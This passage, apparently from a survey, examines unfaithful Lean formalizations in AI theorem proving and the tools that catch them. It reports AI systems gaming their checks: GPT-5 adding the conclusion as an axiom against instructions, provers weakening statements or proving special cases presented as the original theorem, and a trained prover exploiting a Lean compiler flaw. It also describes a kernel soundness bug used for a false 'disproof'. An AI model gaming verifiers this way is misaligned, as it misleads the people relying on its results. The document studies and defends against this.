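The integer sequences are at the other extreme. By one account, a review of AlphaProof Nexus's 44 results found no misformalizations. If those were all of its results, the true error rate could still be as high as about 7%, because at that rate a sample of 44 would contain no errors about one time in twenty. A low rate also fits the formula. Mistakes should be rarer in elementary statements like these, and because the system solved 9% of them, a success was weaker evidence that the statement was flawed.

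According to *OEIS Open*, misformalized conjectures are likely to be easier to resolve. A second checking tool rejected five of Claude Opus 4.8's 147 results on the same set (3%). All five were for conjectures whose Lean versions had "an unusual defect," though a technical defect doesn't necessarily change what a statement means.

The size of a counterexample can suggest whether a disproved statement was flawed. When a formalizer has forgotten a trivial case, the counterexample is usually tiny, like *N* = 1 in Green's problem 58. A model disproved one of Zhi-Wei Sun's conjectures from 2013 with the counterexample *n* = 550,172, which is unlikely to be the result of a forgotten trivial case. Cost is a weaker clue, but if flawed statements are easier to prove or disprove, they should be most common among the cheapest successes, so a reviewer with limited time could start with those.

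Readers of a single announcement usually can't do this calculation. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not." Without the number of failures, a reader can't estimate how often the prover solves faithful problems.

### When the system writes its own statement

If a system writes a new translation for every attempt, the same filter operates within a single problem. Suppose the real problem is far too hard for the system, but 5% of its translations contain a mistake that makes the problem easy, and it proves 60% of these flawed versions. Each attempt then has a 3% chance of producing a proof of the wrong theorem. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one such proof in 50 attempts is 78%.

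Several groups that built such systems in 2026 describe statements changing under pressure to complete a proof. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) calls this "statement drift". When a proof is difficult, the formal statement may gain an assumption or its conclusion may weaken. The system's repair rules required agents to restore the intended statement even if that meant putting a `sorry` back. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for writing proofs of open problems, reports that models sometimes changed a quantifier or proved a special case while presenting the result as the original theorem. It calls this a form of reward hacking, or scoring well on the measure of success without doing the intended task.

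The flaw can also be in a definition. In early experiments for *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026), even strong agents frequently left one unfaithful definition deep in the code that undermined every target theorem. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes an agent that inherited a faulty rule and couldn't tell whether its proof was hard or the definition was wrong. Agents in this position tended to work around the mistake rather than fix it, and it carried over into later statements.

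These reports show that statements change but not why, because the systems' developers were describing failures they had run into, not running controlled tests.

### An experiment on gaming

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether models exploit control over their own formalizations. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 short logic puzzles in English. Each has some premises and a conclusion, and the model has to translate both into Lean and decide whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain. One worked example in the prompt has the premises "The cat is blue" and "If someone is blue then they are nice":

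```
axiom T1 : Blue Cat
axiom R1 : ∀ x : obj, Blue x → Nice x
theorem cat_nice : Nice Cat := R1 Cat T1
```

A model could cheat by adding the conclusion as another axiom, `axiom h : Nice Cat`, and citing it. In an ordinary Lean project, `#print axioms` would immediately reveal the addition. Here every premise is an axiom, so an extra one is harder to notice.

The paper defines gaming as an unfaithful formalization that makes a proof possible when a faithful formalization would not. This definition depends only on the outcome, so it includes mistakes that happen to help.

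In the main experiment, the model wrote the formalization and the proof together, under one of three conditions:

- *Baseline*: the model could choose any answer.
- *Directed*: the prompt told it to prove the conclusion true, and in a separate run to prove it false, or else report failure.
- *Nudged*: the prompt also hinted that a literal translation "may not be sufficient" and left out the example of reporting failure.

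If a model succeeds in both directions on a puzzle with consistent premises, at least one of its formalizations must be unfaithful.

Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming, and 87% to 99% of the outputs compiled. In the baseline, 94% to 98% of the models' "true" and "false" answers were correct. When told to prove a particular answer, the models reported failure in 40% to 76% of cases. There were 124 wrong answers with compiled proofs, and a language model acting as judge rated the formalizations faithful in 95 of them. Some of those 95 came from faulty puzzles, including one whose premises state both that James works in the lab and that he doesn't.

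The hint may still have encouraged some gaming. The judge found unfaithful formalizations behind 17 of 49 wrong answers (35%) in the nudged condition, compared with 12 of 75 (16%) in the other two. The numbers are small and the same puzzles recur across conditions, so the evidence is weak.

In a second experiment, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, then received them back with instructions to supply a proof and change nothing else. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 runs (12%), usually after failed attempts at a proof. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues analyzed, the new axiom asserted the conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever changed the axioms at this stage.

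The setup probably encouraged this behaviour. The prompt asked for complete code with a valid proof, its only example was a success, and the model couldn't go back to correct its first translation. Still, the model had explicit instructions not to modify the axioms. Comparing the two files is enough to detect a violation.

DeepSeek-R1's errors were harder to find because they were in the original translation. In one puzzle, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were the conclusion, so the proof was trivial. Its written reasoning included the observation that this reading "would make the theorem trivial." The answer, "true", was correct, and the judge missed the problem. In another case, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design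 that Max adores, and the judge missed that too.

A manual check of 50 of the judge's verdicts found six missed errors and some false alarms. Gaming could therefore be more common than the results suggest, especially where an unfaithful translation led to the right answer and was not flagged for review.

The experiment also covers only two models, both from 2025, on short puzzles that they could mostly solve. Changing the statement helps a model less on a puzzle it can solve than on a research problem it can't. Gui and colleagues' test with altered theorem statements included a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually restored the original wording. Restoring it made a proof possible in some cases, but the model could have been correcting what looked like a typo.

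### Accident, selection and intent

An unfaithful statement is an *accident* if the system would have made the same mistake whether or not it helped the proof. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) contains a clear example. While formalizing a proof in Isabelle, Claude stated assumptions about a function before defining it, so they could be applied to any function. This made it possible to derive a contradiction, and from that to prove anything. Claude's proofs never did so, though a system looking for shortcuts would have had little reason not to.

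*Selection* can occur even when every mistake is accidental. Some of the system's mistakes make a statement easier to prove and others make it harder or impossible, but the proof checker accepts only results with a valid proof. People see the accepted results, so the mistakes they see are mostly ones that made the proof easier or didn't affect it.

*Intent* means that the system changes the statement because the change makes the proof easier. GPT-5's added axioms come closest to this, since a model doesn't accidentally add the desired conclusion as an axiom after failing to prove it. But a system can change a statement intentionally without intending to deceive. In the Olympics puzzle, GPT-5 added the conclusion as an axiom, completed the proof, and then answered "uncertain" because the axiom wasn't legitimate. It may not always have done so after adding such an axiom, because its wrong "true"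 or "false" answers on the larger of the two puzzle sets rose from 21 to 111 when the jobs were separated.

DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about the medals is more ambiguous. It shows that the model noticed the translation would make the proof trivial, but not that it chose the translation for that reason. Many people would also read "in Tokyo" as "at the Tokyo Olympics".

To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to see the translations that didn't lead to a proof, as well as those that did.

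| What to compare | Accident alone | Selection | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drafts with the accepted ones | Similar errors in both | Helpful errors are more common among the accepted ones | Helpful errors are already common in the drafts |
| Translating only with translating and proving | Similar errors | Similar errors in first drafts | More helpful errors when a proof is required |
| Statements before and after a failed proof | No particular change | Changes in all directions, of which the helpful ones survive | Changes mostly towards easier statements |

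Training complicates the last column. If developers reward a model whenever Lean accepts its work, and the model controls the statement, training will strengthen any habit that makes statements easier to prove. The result could look intentional even if the model never represents the difference between the two theorems. Training can produce such exploits. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) recounts an earlier finding that a trained prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, exploited a flaw in Lean's compiler.

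To distinguish a habit from intent to deceive, researchers could vary whether the model expects anyone to read the statement. A fixed habit of weakening statements should persist in both conditions. If the model weakened statements only when it expected no review, that would be strong evidence of intent.

Instructions alone may not prevent such habits. When AlphaProof Nexus failed on a problem, it often restated the target in slightly different words as a helper lemma and left `sorry` in place of the lemma's proof. Tsoukalas and colleagues told it not to do this, but it continued. This didn't work, because the `sorry` was visible and the system couldn't edit the main theorem. Other developers also fix the statement in advance. *Turing Agent* (2026) uses one agent to state and review the main theorem and another to prove it, and *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*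 (2026) describes a prover that can't edit the statement it receives.

Fixing the statement before the proof search begins prevents the prover from weakening it. It doesn't remove the selection effect across a large collection, because the prover will still succeed most often on statements that were already flawed.

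## What do checking tools and human reviewers guarantee about the statement?

Several tools can confirm that a submission proves a formal statement chosen beforehand, and not an easier one that resembles it. The tools can't check whether that statement expresses the intended theorem, so people still have to judge that. It helps if they write the statement before anyone looks for a proof, test its definitions on known examples, and run a prover on it to see whether it is suspiciously easy.

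### Comparing a submission with a trusted statement

Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead. It counts "un-reviewed AI-generated proofs and programs" as malicious, presumably because nobody has looked at what the code does. For an honest proof, the double tick and the list of axioms are normally enough. For a possibly malicious one, the manual recommends a tool called Comparator.

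The Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, created Comparator. According to the tool's page in Lean's package index, Reservoir's *Comparator*, the FRO developed it to support AIMO, a series of AI mathematics competitions, and its goal of making Lean evaluation of language models trustworthy. In a December 2025 chat thread, *Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025), Jason Rute credited the tool to Henrik Böving and called it a beta version at best. Within a year, at least two benchmarks depended on it.

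The user gives Comparator two files. The *challenge* contains the trusted statement, with a `sorry` where the proof would go. For Fermat's Last Theorem, it could be this:

```
theorem flt : ∀ a b c n : ℕ,
    0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c → n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n := by sorry
```

The *solution* contains the same theorem with a proof. Comparator compiles both files in a sandbox, so that the submitted code can't interfere with the rest of the computer, and then checks three things:

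- The theorem in the solution is identical to the one in the challenge, and so is every definition it depends on, directly or indirectly.
- The proof uses only axioms from a permitted list, normally the standard three.
- The kernel accepts the whole solution when it goes through it again from the start.

These checks rule out statement drift in the final theorem. If an agent struggles with a proof and adds a hypothesis or changes a definition, its statement no longer matches the trusted one. The checks reject extra axioms, like the ones GPT-5 added to its logic puzzles, because they aren't on the permitted list. The comparison is literal, so a proof of a stronger theorem also fails until the submitter adds a final step, usually short, that derives the trusted statement from it.

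SafeVerify makes much the same comparison on compiled files. It checks that the submission contains the trusted theorem with unchanged definitions, uses no extra axioms and passes the kernel's check again. Reservoir's page on SafeVerify lists some things it doesn't check, such as keywords that make Lean run code other than the definition's. These keywords matter mainly when the submission is a program that people will run, because a mathematical proof normally depends only on the definition.

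For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom ran Comparator in a separate container with a clean copy of Lean. The model works in another container, and only the source code it writes leaves that container. Changes the model makes to its own copy of Mathlib or of the problem therefore can't affect Comparator's verdict.

### What the comparison leaves open

If Comparator accepts a submission, a reader only has to check that the challenge states the right theorem. For Fermat's Last Theorem, that means reading one line instead of 13 million. But Comparator accepts a valid proof of whatever is in the challenge. If the challenge were version (C) of the extreme value theorem, which has its quantifiers in the wrong order, a trivial proof would pass all three checks. The manual lists "no human error or misleading presentation" in the trusted file among the remaining assumptions.

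The user also has to trust every file that the challenge imports. Usually that means Mathlib, which experts have reviewed. Reservoir's *Lean Eval* describes a benchmark whose authors write each trusted statement once and count a problem as solved only if Comparator accepts the submission. The benchmark supplies the AI-generated library Tau Ceti alongside Mathlib. Anyone who writes a benchmark statement using a Tau Ceti definition has to check that definition too.

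It also matters who wrote the challenge. Xena's discussion of Lech's conjecture links to a Lean file in the `ComparatorChallenges` folder of OpenAI's repository. The file's main theorem is only the paper's Corollary 5.4, so a submission can pass without proving the conjecture.

In a Lean community thread, one participant wanted a program that would extract a short challenge from thousands of lines of AI-generated code, so that people could check it by hand. Another replied that this looked like "an easy trap for correctness", because the tool assumes that the challenge is trustworthy. The extraction would still be useful if people read the result as critically as they would a stranger's code, instead of trusting it because it is in the right format.

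Comparator is weaker when the solver has to fill in a definition as well as a proof. Reservoir gives this example:

```
def ChallengeSolution : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution := sorry
```

The solver should replace the first `sorry` with `True` or `False`. But the solver can also put `RiemannHypothesis` there, which makes the theorem trivial, like the circular answers to olympiad problems. Reservoir therefore says that someone or something else must always check what the solver put there.

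Benchmark designers can often avoid leaving a blank for the answer. *Formal Conjectures* used to have one for yes-or-no questions, but now states the claim directly, partly to suit external verifiers. *FrontierMath Erdős* allows only proofs and disproofs of fixed statements. One of its problems, the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly 1 apart share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each number. This wouldn't work for a problem with infinitely many possible answers.

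### The kernel bug of July 2026

Comparator relies on the kernel, and in the summer of 2026 the kernel turned out to have a serious bug. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

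Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it, but it was invalid. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the proof exploited a programming mistake. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, from which Lean can derive any statement. The developers had a fix an hour after the report.

The mistake concerned types that refer to themselves inside another type, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates such a definition into a simpler one before checking it. In some cases, the translation dropped part of the definition, so the kernel never checked that part. Lean's outer layers do check it, so the bug could only be triggered by a program that sent a definition directly to the kernel, not by ordinary Lean code. De Moura stresses that the fault was in the implementation,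 not in Lean's logic.

VulnCheck's security advisory *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists all versions of Lean 4 before 4.32.2 as affected and rates the severity as medium. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) warns that the bug could be exploited even with Comparator. A bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol earlier that month could not be exploited with Comparator, which keeps the malicious program and the kernel in separate processes. That bug worked only if the two ran in the same process, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026).

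Users can guard against such bugs by running a second kernel that someone else wrote, but this only helps if its mistakes are different and they keep it up to date. The main one at the time was nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda didn't have the same bug, but Kumar's proof also passed a week-old version of it by exploiting an unrelated mistake. A fix for that mistake already existed, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Another checker, lean4lean, had the kernel's bug because its code for these types was ported from the kernel.

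Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, saw little value in storing full proofs so that an independent checker can recheck them. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had let through.

De Moura's post-mortem, published two days later, contains some evidence against Paulson's objection. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had helped the developers search the kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity. They found further mistakes, and nanoda caught all of them. But these mistakes came from a deliberate search rather than from a false theorem that someone had announced, so they answer only part of the objection.

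Lean has since added a command that rechecks a project with four additional kernels, which de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a proof of `False` unless set theory is inconsistent or the software that runs it has a bug. Claude wrote the kernel and its proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a developer at the Lean FRO. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, but de Moura says the current method of exporting proofs to external kernels doesn't scale to the largest projects.

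According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), people turned to con-leche when Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner also writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

None of this helps with misformalizations. The fault in Kumar's file was in the proof, and a better kernel rejects it. If the fault is in the statement, every kernel, including the verified ones, will accept a valid proof of that statement. Sound kernels do matter to one argument about statements, however. Buzzard's best evidence that the definitions in the classification of finite simple groups are correct is that Axiom's code proves the theorem, and that evidence would be worthless if the proof had exploited a kernel bug.

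### Writing the statement before the proof

A trusted statement is most useful if people write it before anyone has a proof, because nobody can then adjust it to suit the proof. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* did this for the Jacobian conjecture, the Hopf problem and the breakdown of Navier–Stokes solutions.

When the collection links to an outside proof, it also records whether the proof is for the collection's exact statement or for an equivalent one in another Lean file. In the second case, a person has to decide whether the two statements really are equivalent.

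A formalizer who writes the statement early can't use a proof to catch mistakes in it, as Myers warned with the olympiad problems. Writing the statement in advance therefore protects it against tampering but may leave more accidental mistakes in it. If someone finds a mistake later, they can correct the statement openly and require a new proof, as happened with Erdős Problem 728.

When no trusted statement exists, a person can write one and prevent the AI from changing it. Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* quotes a post by Terence Tao about Erdős Problem 367. Google's Gemini Deep Think proved an identity that the solution needed, and Tao made the argument more elementary. Boris Alexeev then used Aristotle to formalize the proof in Lean, but wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits". The formalization took two to three hours, and writing the statement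 was presumably a small part of that.

Writing the formal statement by hand protects against an AI system stating an easier theorem to simplify its own task, but mistakes are still common in hand-written collections. On textbook material, the newest models may already make fewer mistakes than people. A reasonable alternative is to have one AI system draft the statement and a person review it before it goes to a prover.

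### Expert review

Adamczewski and Bloom did roughly this for part of *FrontierMath Erdős*. They took 50 of its 68 conjectures from *Formal Conjectures*. For the other 18, an AI pipeline wrote the Lean statements, and Bloom reviewed each one to confirm that it faithfully represented the original problem. He is unusually well qualified for this because he runs the catalogue of Erdős problems and had chosen which version of each question the benchmark should use. A reviewer with that background can notice a missing condition that comparing the statement with the source text would not reveal.

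The other 50 statements had already gone through review at *Formal Conjectures*. Before the collection's release in May 2025, core maintainers of Mathlib and outside experts audited the initial problems. Every contribution since then has needed approval from human reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. The reviewers increasingly use language models to compare the code with its source.

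Even so, the audit of 100 statements from the collection found at least 14 unfaithful. At that rate, about seven of the 50 statements in the benchmark would be unfaithful. The true number could be lower, because the benchmark's problems are prominent and Bloom chose between versions when several were available. It could also be higher, because most of the audited statements were of solved problems, where mistakes are easier to find. Human review did no better with Browning and colleagues' *Annals* theorems, where 11 of 50 statements still contained mistakes after review.

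### Tests and provers

*Formal Conjectures* encourages contributors to test definitions the way programmers test functions, on cases where they know the right answer. The collection contains 2,144 test statements and 608 interface lemmas, which are general facts about a new definition that later users can cite. Together they make up 36.4% of its statements. Lean can prove many of the tests automatically. The tests are especially useful for the project's 251 files of definitions and lemmas missing from Mathlib, since a mistake in one of those files could affect several problems.

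A test would have caught the definition of polynomial growth that accidentally covered only finite groups. The obvious test is to prove that the integers have polynomial growth, and anyone trying this with the faulty definition would get stuck at *n* = 0. But a contributor who tested only the group with a single element would not have noticed the error, because that group has polynomial growth under both the faulty definition and the corrected one.

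Tests of a definition also do not check how the conjecture uses it. The tests of the function *f* in Problem 1054 pass even when the bracket in the main statement is misplaced.

To test a whole statement, contributors can add special cases with known answers. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians conjecture that one exists for every size divisible by 4. *Formal Conjectures* suggests stating the general conjecture alongside the solved cases, which go up to size 664, and the first open case, size 668. If a prover disproved one of the solved cases, the definition would be wrong.

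The project's AlphaProof runs can expose mistakes of any type, including ones that nobody thought to test for. Because the search for a proof doesn't use the source text, it can even expose errors in the source, such as the likely typo in Erdős's paper behind Problem 918. But AlphaProof finds only mistakes that make a statement easy to prove or disprove. If a mistake makes a statement weaker but still hard to prove, a proof of it looks like a genuine success.

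### Buzzard's four questions

In his November post on Xena, Buzzard recommends asking four questions about any Lean project, particularly one that AI generated:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

The first question needs a human reader, but software can do nearly all the work of answering the other three. Compiling the project answers the second, though Buzzard does this in a sandbox because unknown code could in theory delete his files. Comparator answers the third if the challenge is right, and running several kernels mostly answers the fourth.

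Buzzard thinks Lean code is an important signal once a project has passed these tests. A sign error has already led to the retraction of three papers from OpenAI's October release, none of which came with Lean code.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies the four questions to the 26 Lean files on the site, which AI agents write. Two files had stopped compiling under the newest version of Lean, and the agents repaired them without changing any statements. Lean's kernel, a second run of it and the four additional kernels accepted all 26 files in their final form. Eight theorems in other files depended on the axiom of choice in the newest version, although the site had said they didn't. A change in Lean's own library caused this dependence and didn't affect what the theorems mean.

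For the first question, the agents compared every sentence on the site about these files with the Lean code. They found 13 that claimed more than the files prove, and listed 20 further possible mismatches to deal with later. In most of those 20, the file proves something exact about its own definition, but the page describes what that definition is supposed to represent. The agents reread all 13 before correcting them, but no human seems to have checked the count. Still, the statements on the pages needed far more correction than the proofs did.

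### What gets through, and what it costs to look

Each practice misses some mistakes that another would catch, as these examples show.

| Mistake | What can expose it | What misses it |
|---|---|---|
| A hypothesis added during the proof search | Comparator or SafeVerify, with a trusted statement | The kernel and the list of axioms |
| "Polynomial growth" that covers only finite groups | A test on the integers | Comparator; a test on a finite group |
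| The misplaced bracket in Problem 1054 | A prover; a careful Lean reader | Tests of the function *f* |
| The missing "for large *N*" in Green's Problem 58 | A prover; an expert in the subject | A word-for-word comparison with the source |
| The likely typo behind Problem 918 | A prover; a reader of the 1968 paper | A word-for-word comparison with the 1969 paper |
| The easier version of Problem 124 | Someone who knows the 1996 paper | A word-for-word comparison with the 1997 text |
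| A unit-distance theorem that assumes a deep result | Anyone who reads the Lean statement closely | The list of axioms and every kernel |

Comparator and extra kernels take computing power but hardly any expert time. The same is true of provers until they succeed, when a person has to look at the result. Tests take some thought to choose but little work to prove. Reading takes the most expert time, and the amount varies enormously. Buzzard needed less than five minutes to compile and check the counterexample about group schemes, while Browning and colleagues spent ten months writing and reviewing 50 statements from the *Annals*.

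People can save most of this time by reading a statement closely only after someone has proved or disproved it. When Google DeepMind ran AlphaProof Nexus on 353 Erdős statements, its experts needed to check only the few that the system resolved. But they then have to decide what Erdős meant when they already know which version the system can prove. Bloom avoided this by settling questions of interpretation for his benchmark in advance. At five minutes each, reading all 68 statements would take less than six hours, so reviewers could check a benchmark of that size both before and after the proof search.

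Humans may be able to review even the classification of finite simple groups. An expert who could check 100 lines of definitions an hour would need 56 hours for the 5,600 lines that matter, or about a week and a half of full-time work.

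## Can a machine check faithfulness?

Experts take a long time to read formal statements, so researchers have tried to automate the checking. The best programs now agree with expert reviewers about as often as the reviewers agree with each other. But each program compares the formal statement with another text, such as a second formal statement or an English sentence. A mistake in that text, or in the program's reading of it, leads to a wrong verdict.

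### Proving each statement from the other

Suppose someone has a formal statement they trust (the *reference*) and wants to know whether a new candidate means the same thing. An obvious test is to have Lean prove the candidate from the reference and the reference from the candidate. This test is far too generous. *SemantEq* gives two statements that pass it:

```
Nat.Prime 5
Irrational (Real.sqrt 2)
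```

A prover using Mathlib can prove both that 5 is prime and that √2 is irrational, so it can show that each statement implies the other without using the premise. A stronger prover will match more unrelated pairs in this way. Lean's built-in equality, which unfolds definitions and computes, is instead too strict. It treats *x* + *y* = *z* and *y* + *x* = *z* as different statements, though it accepts 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 = 2 as the same.

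*Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise called BEq, which restricts the proof. BEq assumes one statement and asks a language model to prove the other. The proof must use the assumed statement and can use only a few tactics. On 200 pairs labeled by experts, BEq agreed with the experts 90.5% of the time and never accepted a pair they had labeled different.

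BEq+, by Poiroux and colleagues, replaces the language model with a fixed list of strategies. The simplest is a library search that may cite only the assumed statement, because otherwise unrelated true theorems would count as equivalent. On 3,752 translations that people had judged, this strategy alone identified 30.9% of the faithful ones, and the full list identified 48.3%.

Even restricted tactics can prove two statements equivalent when they express different theorems. In one pair from that collection, the reference is that multiplication modulo *n* is associative, and the candidate is a different identity about remainders of natural numbers. BEq+ accepted the pair because Lean's automation can prove each statement without making real use of the other.

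*SemantEq* instead limits the steps that may turn one statement into the other. Each step may rearrange the logic, rewrite with an equation or an "if and only if" from the library, change variables, or weaken the statement, such as by dropping part of the conclusion. These steps must lead from each statement to the other. For example, one version of an olympiad problem divides a sum of 90 terms by 90, and another divides each term by 90. Two library equations convert one version into the other without proving the identity that the problem is about.

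On 1,303 pairs, a search for such chains made no false acceptances and recognized 65.6% of the equivalent pairs. BEq+ recognized 61.8% and made ten false acceptances. These figures use revised labels, in which the researchers changed 102 pairs from "equivalent" to "not equivalent". They had reviewed 88 of those pairs because their own programs failed to match them, though a person made every final decision. With the original labels, the search still made no false acceptances but recognized only 51.4% of the equivalent pairs.

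The same researchers tried the naive test with a strong prover, GPT-5.6 Sol, asking it to prove both directions for 104 pairs that were not equivalent. When the instructions didn't restrict the method of proof, it succeeded for 45 pairs. A program that audits the finished proofs for forbidden steps rejected all 45.

All these methods need a correct reference. A candidate with the same mistake as the reference will pass, and nearly a third of ProofNet's published Lean 4 statements contained mistakes. A new theorem usually has no reference, and whoever writes one must still check that it is faithful to the theorem.

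### Translating back into English

When no reference is available, one model can translate the Lean code back into English, and another can judge whether the result matches the source. This method gave the translator Herald an inflated accuracy of 97%. In *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning*, Yousefzadeh and Cao (2025) find the approach interesting but consider the judge used for Herald too inaccurate for practical use.

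The inaccuracy may arise partly because a model that has read the informal statement tends to interpret the formal one as matching it. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. Someone asks for a program that sorts a list, but the formal specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification. A model that has just read "sort a list" is likely to interpret the specification as describing sorting.

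Their tool therefore has one model describe the formal statement in English without seeing the original request. A second model compares that description with the request without seeing the code. To test the tool, they introduced errors into some correct statements and reworded others without changing their meaning, for instance by adding a double negation, so that a judge couldn't score well just by noticing edits.

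On the Lean statements, the tool accepted about 87% of the faithful ones and rejected 88% of the unfaithful ones. A single model that saw both the English and the code, given the same list of harmless rewrites, accepted about 70% of the faithful ones and rejected 96% of the unfaithful ones. The tool has the higher average of the two rates, but the single model is safer for someone who mainly wants to avoid accepting a proof of the wrong theorem. In a variant where the judge also saw the code, the tool's advantage shrank as the judge improved and almost vanished with the strongest judge.

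*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) adds a third translation, from the new English text back into Lean, and compares the two Lean versions. If they differ, at least one of the translations changed the meaning, but the first translation could still be wrong even if they agree, because two accurate translations after it would reproduce its mistake. Catching that mistake requires comparing the new English text with the original, and the paper adds a check based on natural-language inference.

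### Language models as judges

Many researchers show a model the English and the Lean and ask whether they match. Zhang and colleagues tested their own rule, which requires high grades from two models, on a random sample of 59 statements translated by Aristotle. It agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 54 times (91.5%). LeanScorer, an earlier automatic rule, agreed 45 times. Pairs of the human reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of the cases, so a judge has little room to do better on labels like these.

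People disagree even more about finer distinctions. In *Beyond Gold Standards* (2025), two evaluators ranked three formalizations of each statement. Their rankings were identical for 38% of miniF2F statements and 22% of ProofNet statements. Random rankings without ties would be identical about 17% of the time.

An automatic judge can be reliable enough to compare two translators but not to certify the translation of a single theorem. The judge for *ReForm* accepted nearly as many of its ProofNet translations as human checkers did, but it could have made many mistakes and still reached a similar total if its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancelled out. Individual grades can also be erratic, as when GPT-5.2 gave one translation 10 out of 10 and an essentially identical one 2.

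### Testing what follows from a statement

*The Faithfulness Gap* automates a check similar to trying a definition on a few examples. In its method, Bidirectional Provability Fingerprinting, a language model reads the English theorem and proposes *probes*, some that should follow from the theorem and some that should not. A model translates the probes into Lean, and a prover then has up to 30 seconds to derive each one from the candidate formal statement. The system compares the resulting pattern of successes and failures, called the candidate's fingerprint, with the predicted pattern.

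To find useful probes, the system introduces an error into the theorem and asks for probes that distinguish the altered version from the original. For example, a function that is continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there, which roughly means that it can't become arbitrarily steep. A candidate that omits "closed" implies that 1/*x* is uniformly continuous between 0 and 1, which is false, so this probe exposes the omission.

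The paper's benchmark, DriftBench, has more than 2,100 pairs of English and Lean statements, with errors introduced by fixed rules. The researchers set each method to raise false alarms on about 3% of the faithful statements. Fingerprinting then detected 89.6% of the unfaithful ones, compared with 63.3% for a model judge and 58.9% for back-translation. They also compared the methods with experts on 384 translations written by a model, measuring agreement by kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.77 between fingerprinting and the experts, 0.58 between the model judge and the experts, and 0.81 between two experts.

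In *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), experts review the tests in advance. If the intended theorem is "*A* implies both *B* and *C*", the tests could be "*A* implies *B*" and "*A* implies *C*". The candidate must imply each test, and the tests together must imply the candidate. The tests together amount to the reference statement, so this is another way to compare a candidate with a reference. Writing the tests takes about ten minutes per problem, and the same tests can be used to check any number of candidates.

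This method's verdicts matched those of experts on 98.8% of the outputs from six AI setups, compared with 80.6% for BEq+. Checking only whether the code compiled gave the same verdict as the experts on 17.8%, which suggests that about 82% of the outputs compiled but were unfaithful. A program that rejected every output would therefore have matched the experts on at least 82%, more than BEq+ did.

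The following table collects the main results. The tests differ too much for the numbers to rank the methods.

| Method | Needs a reference? | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEq | Yes | 200 pairs with expert labels | 90.5% correct |
| BEq+ | Yes | 1,303 pairs with revised human labels | Accepts 61.8% of equivalent pairs, with ten false acceptances |
| SemantEq search | Yes | The same pairs | Accepts 65.6% of equivalent pairs, with no false acceptances |
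| Blind back-translation | No | 1,296 Lean statements, labels known from how the test was built | 87.9%, averaged over faithful and unfaithful statements |
| Two model judges | No | 59 translations by Aristotle | 91.5% agreement with the human majority |
| Fingerprinting | No | 384 model-written translations | Kappa of 0.77 with experts |
| Expert-reviewed tests | Yes | Outputs of six AI setups | 98.8% agreement with experts |

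### One theorem, two methods

The three Lean versions of "every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum" show how two of these methods can fail in different places. Version (A) is correct and requires the set to be nonempty. Version (B) omits this requirement and is false. Version (C) has the quantifiers in the wrong order, which makes it trivially true.

| Version | Blind back-translation | Consequence tests with a strong prover |
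|---|---|---|
| (A) | A strict judge may object to the extra word "nonempty" | Passes |
| (B) | Passes, because the English matches the original | Fails, because it implies that the empty set has an element |
| (C) | Fails, because the English describes a different claim | Passes |

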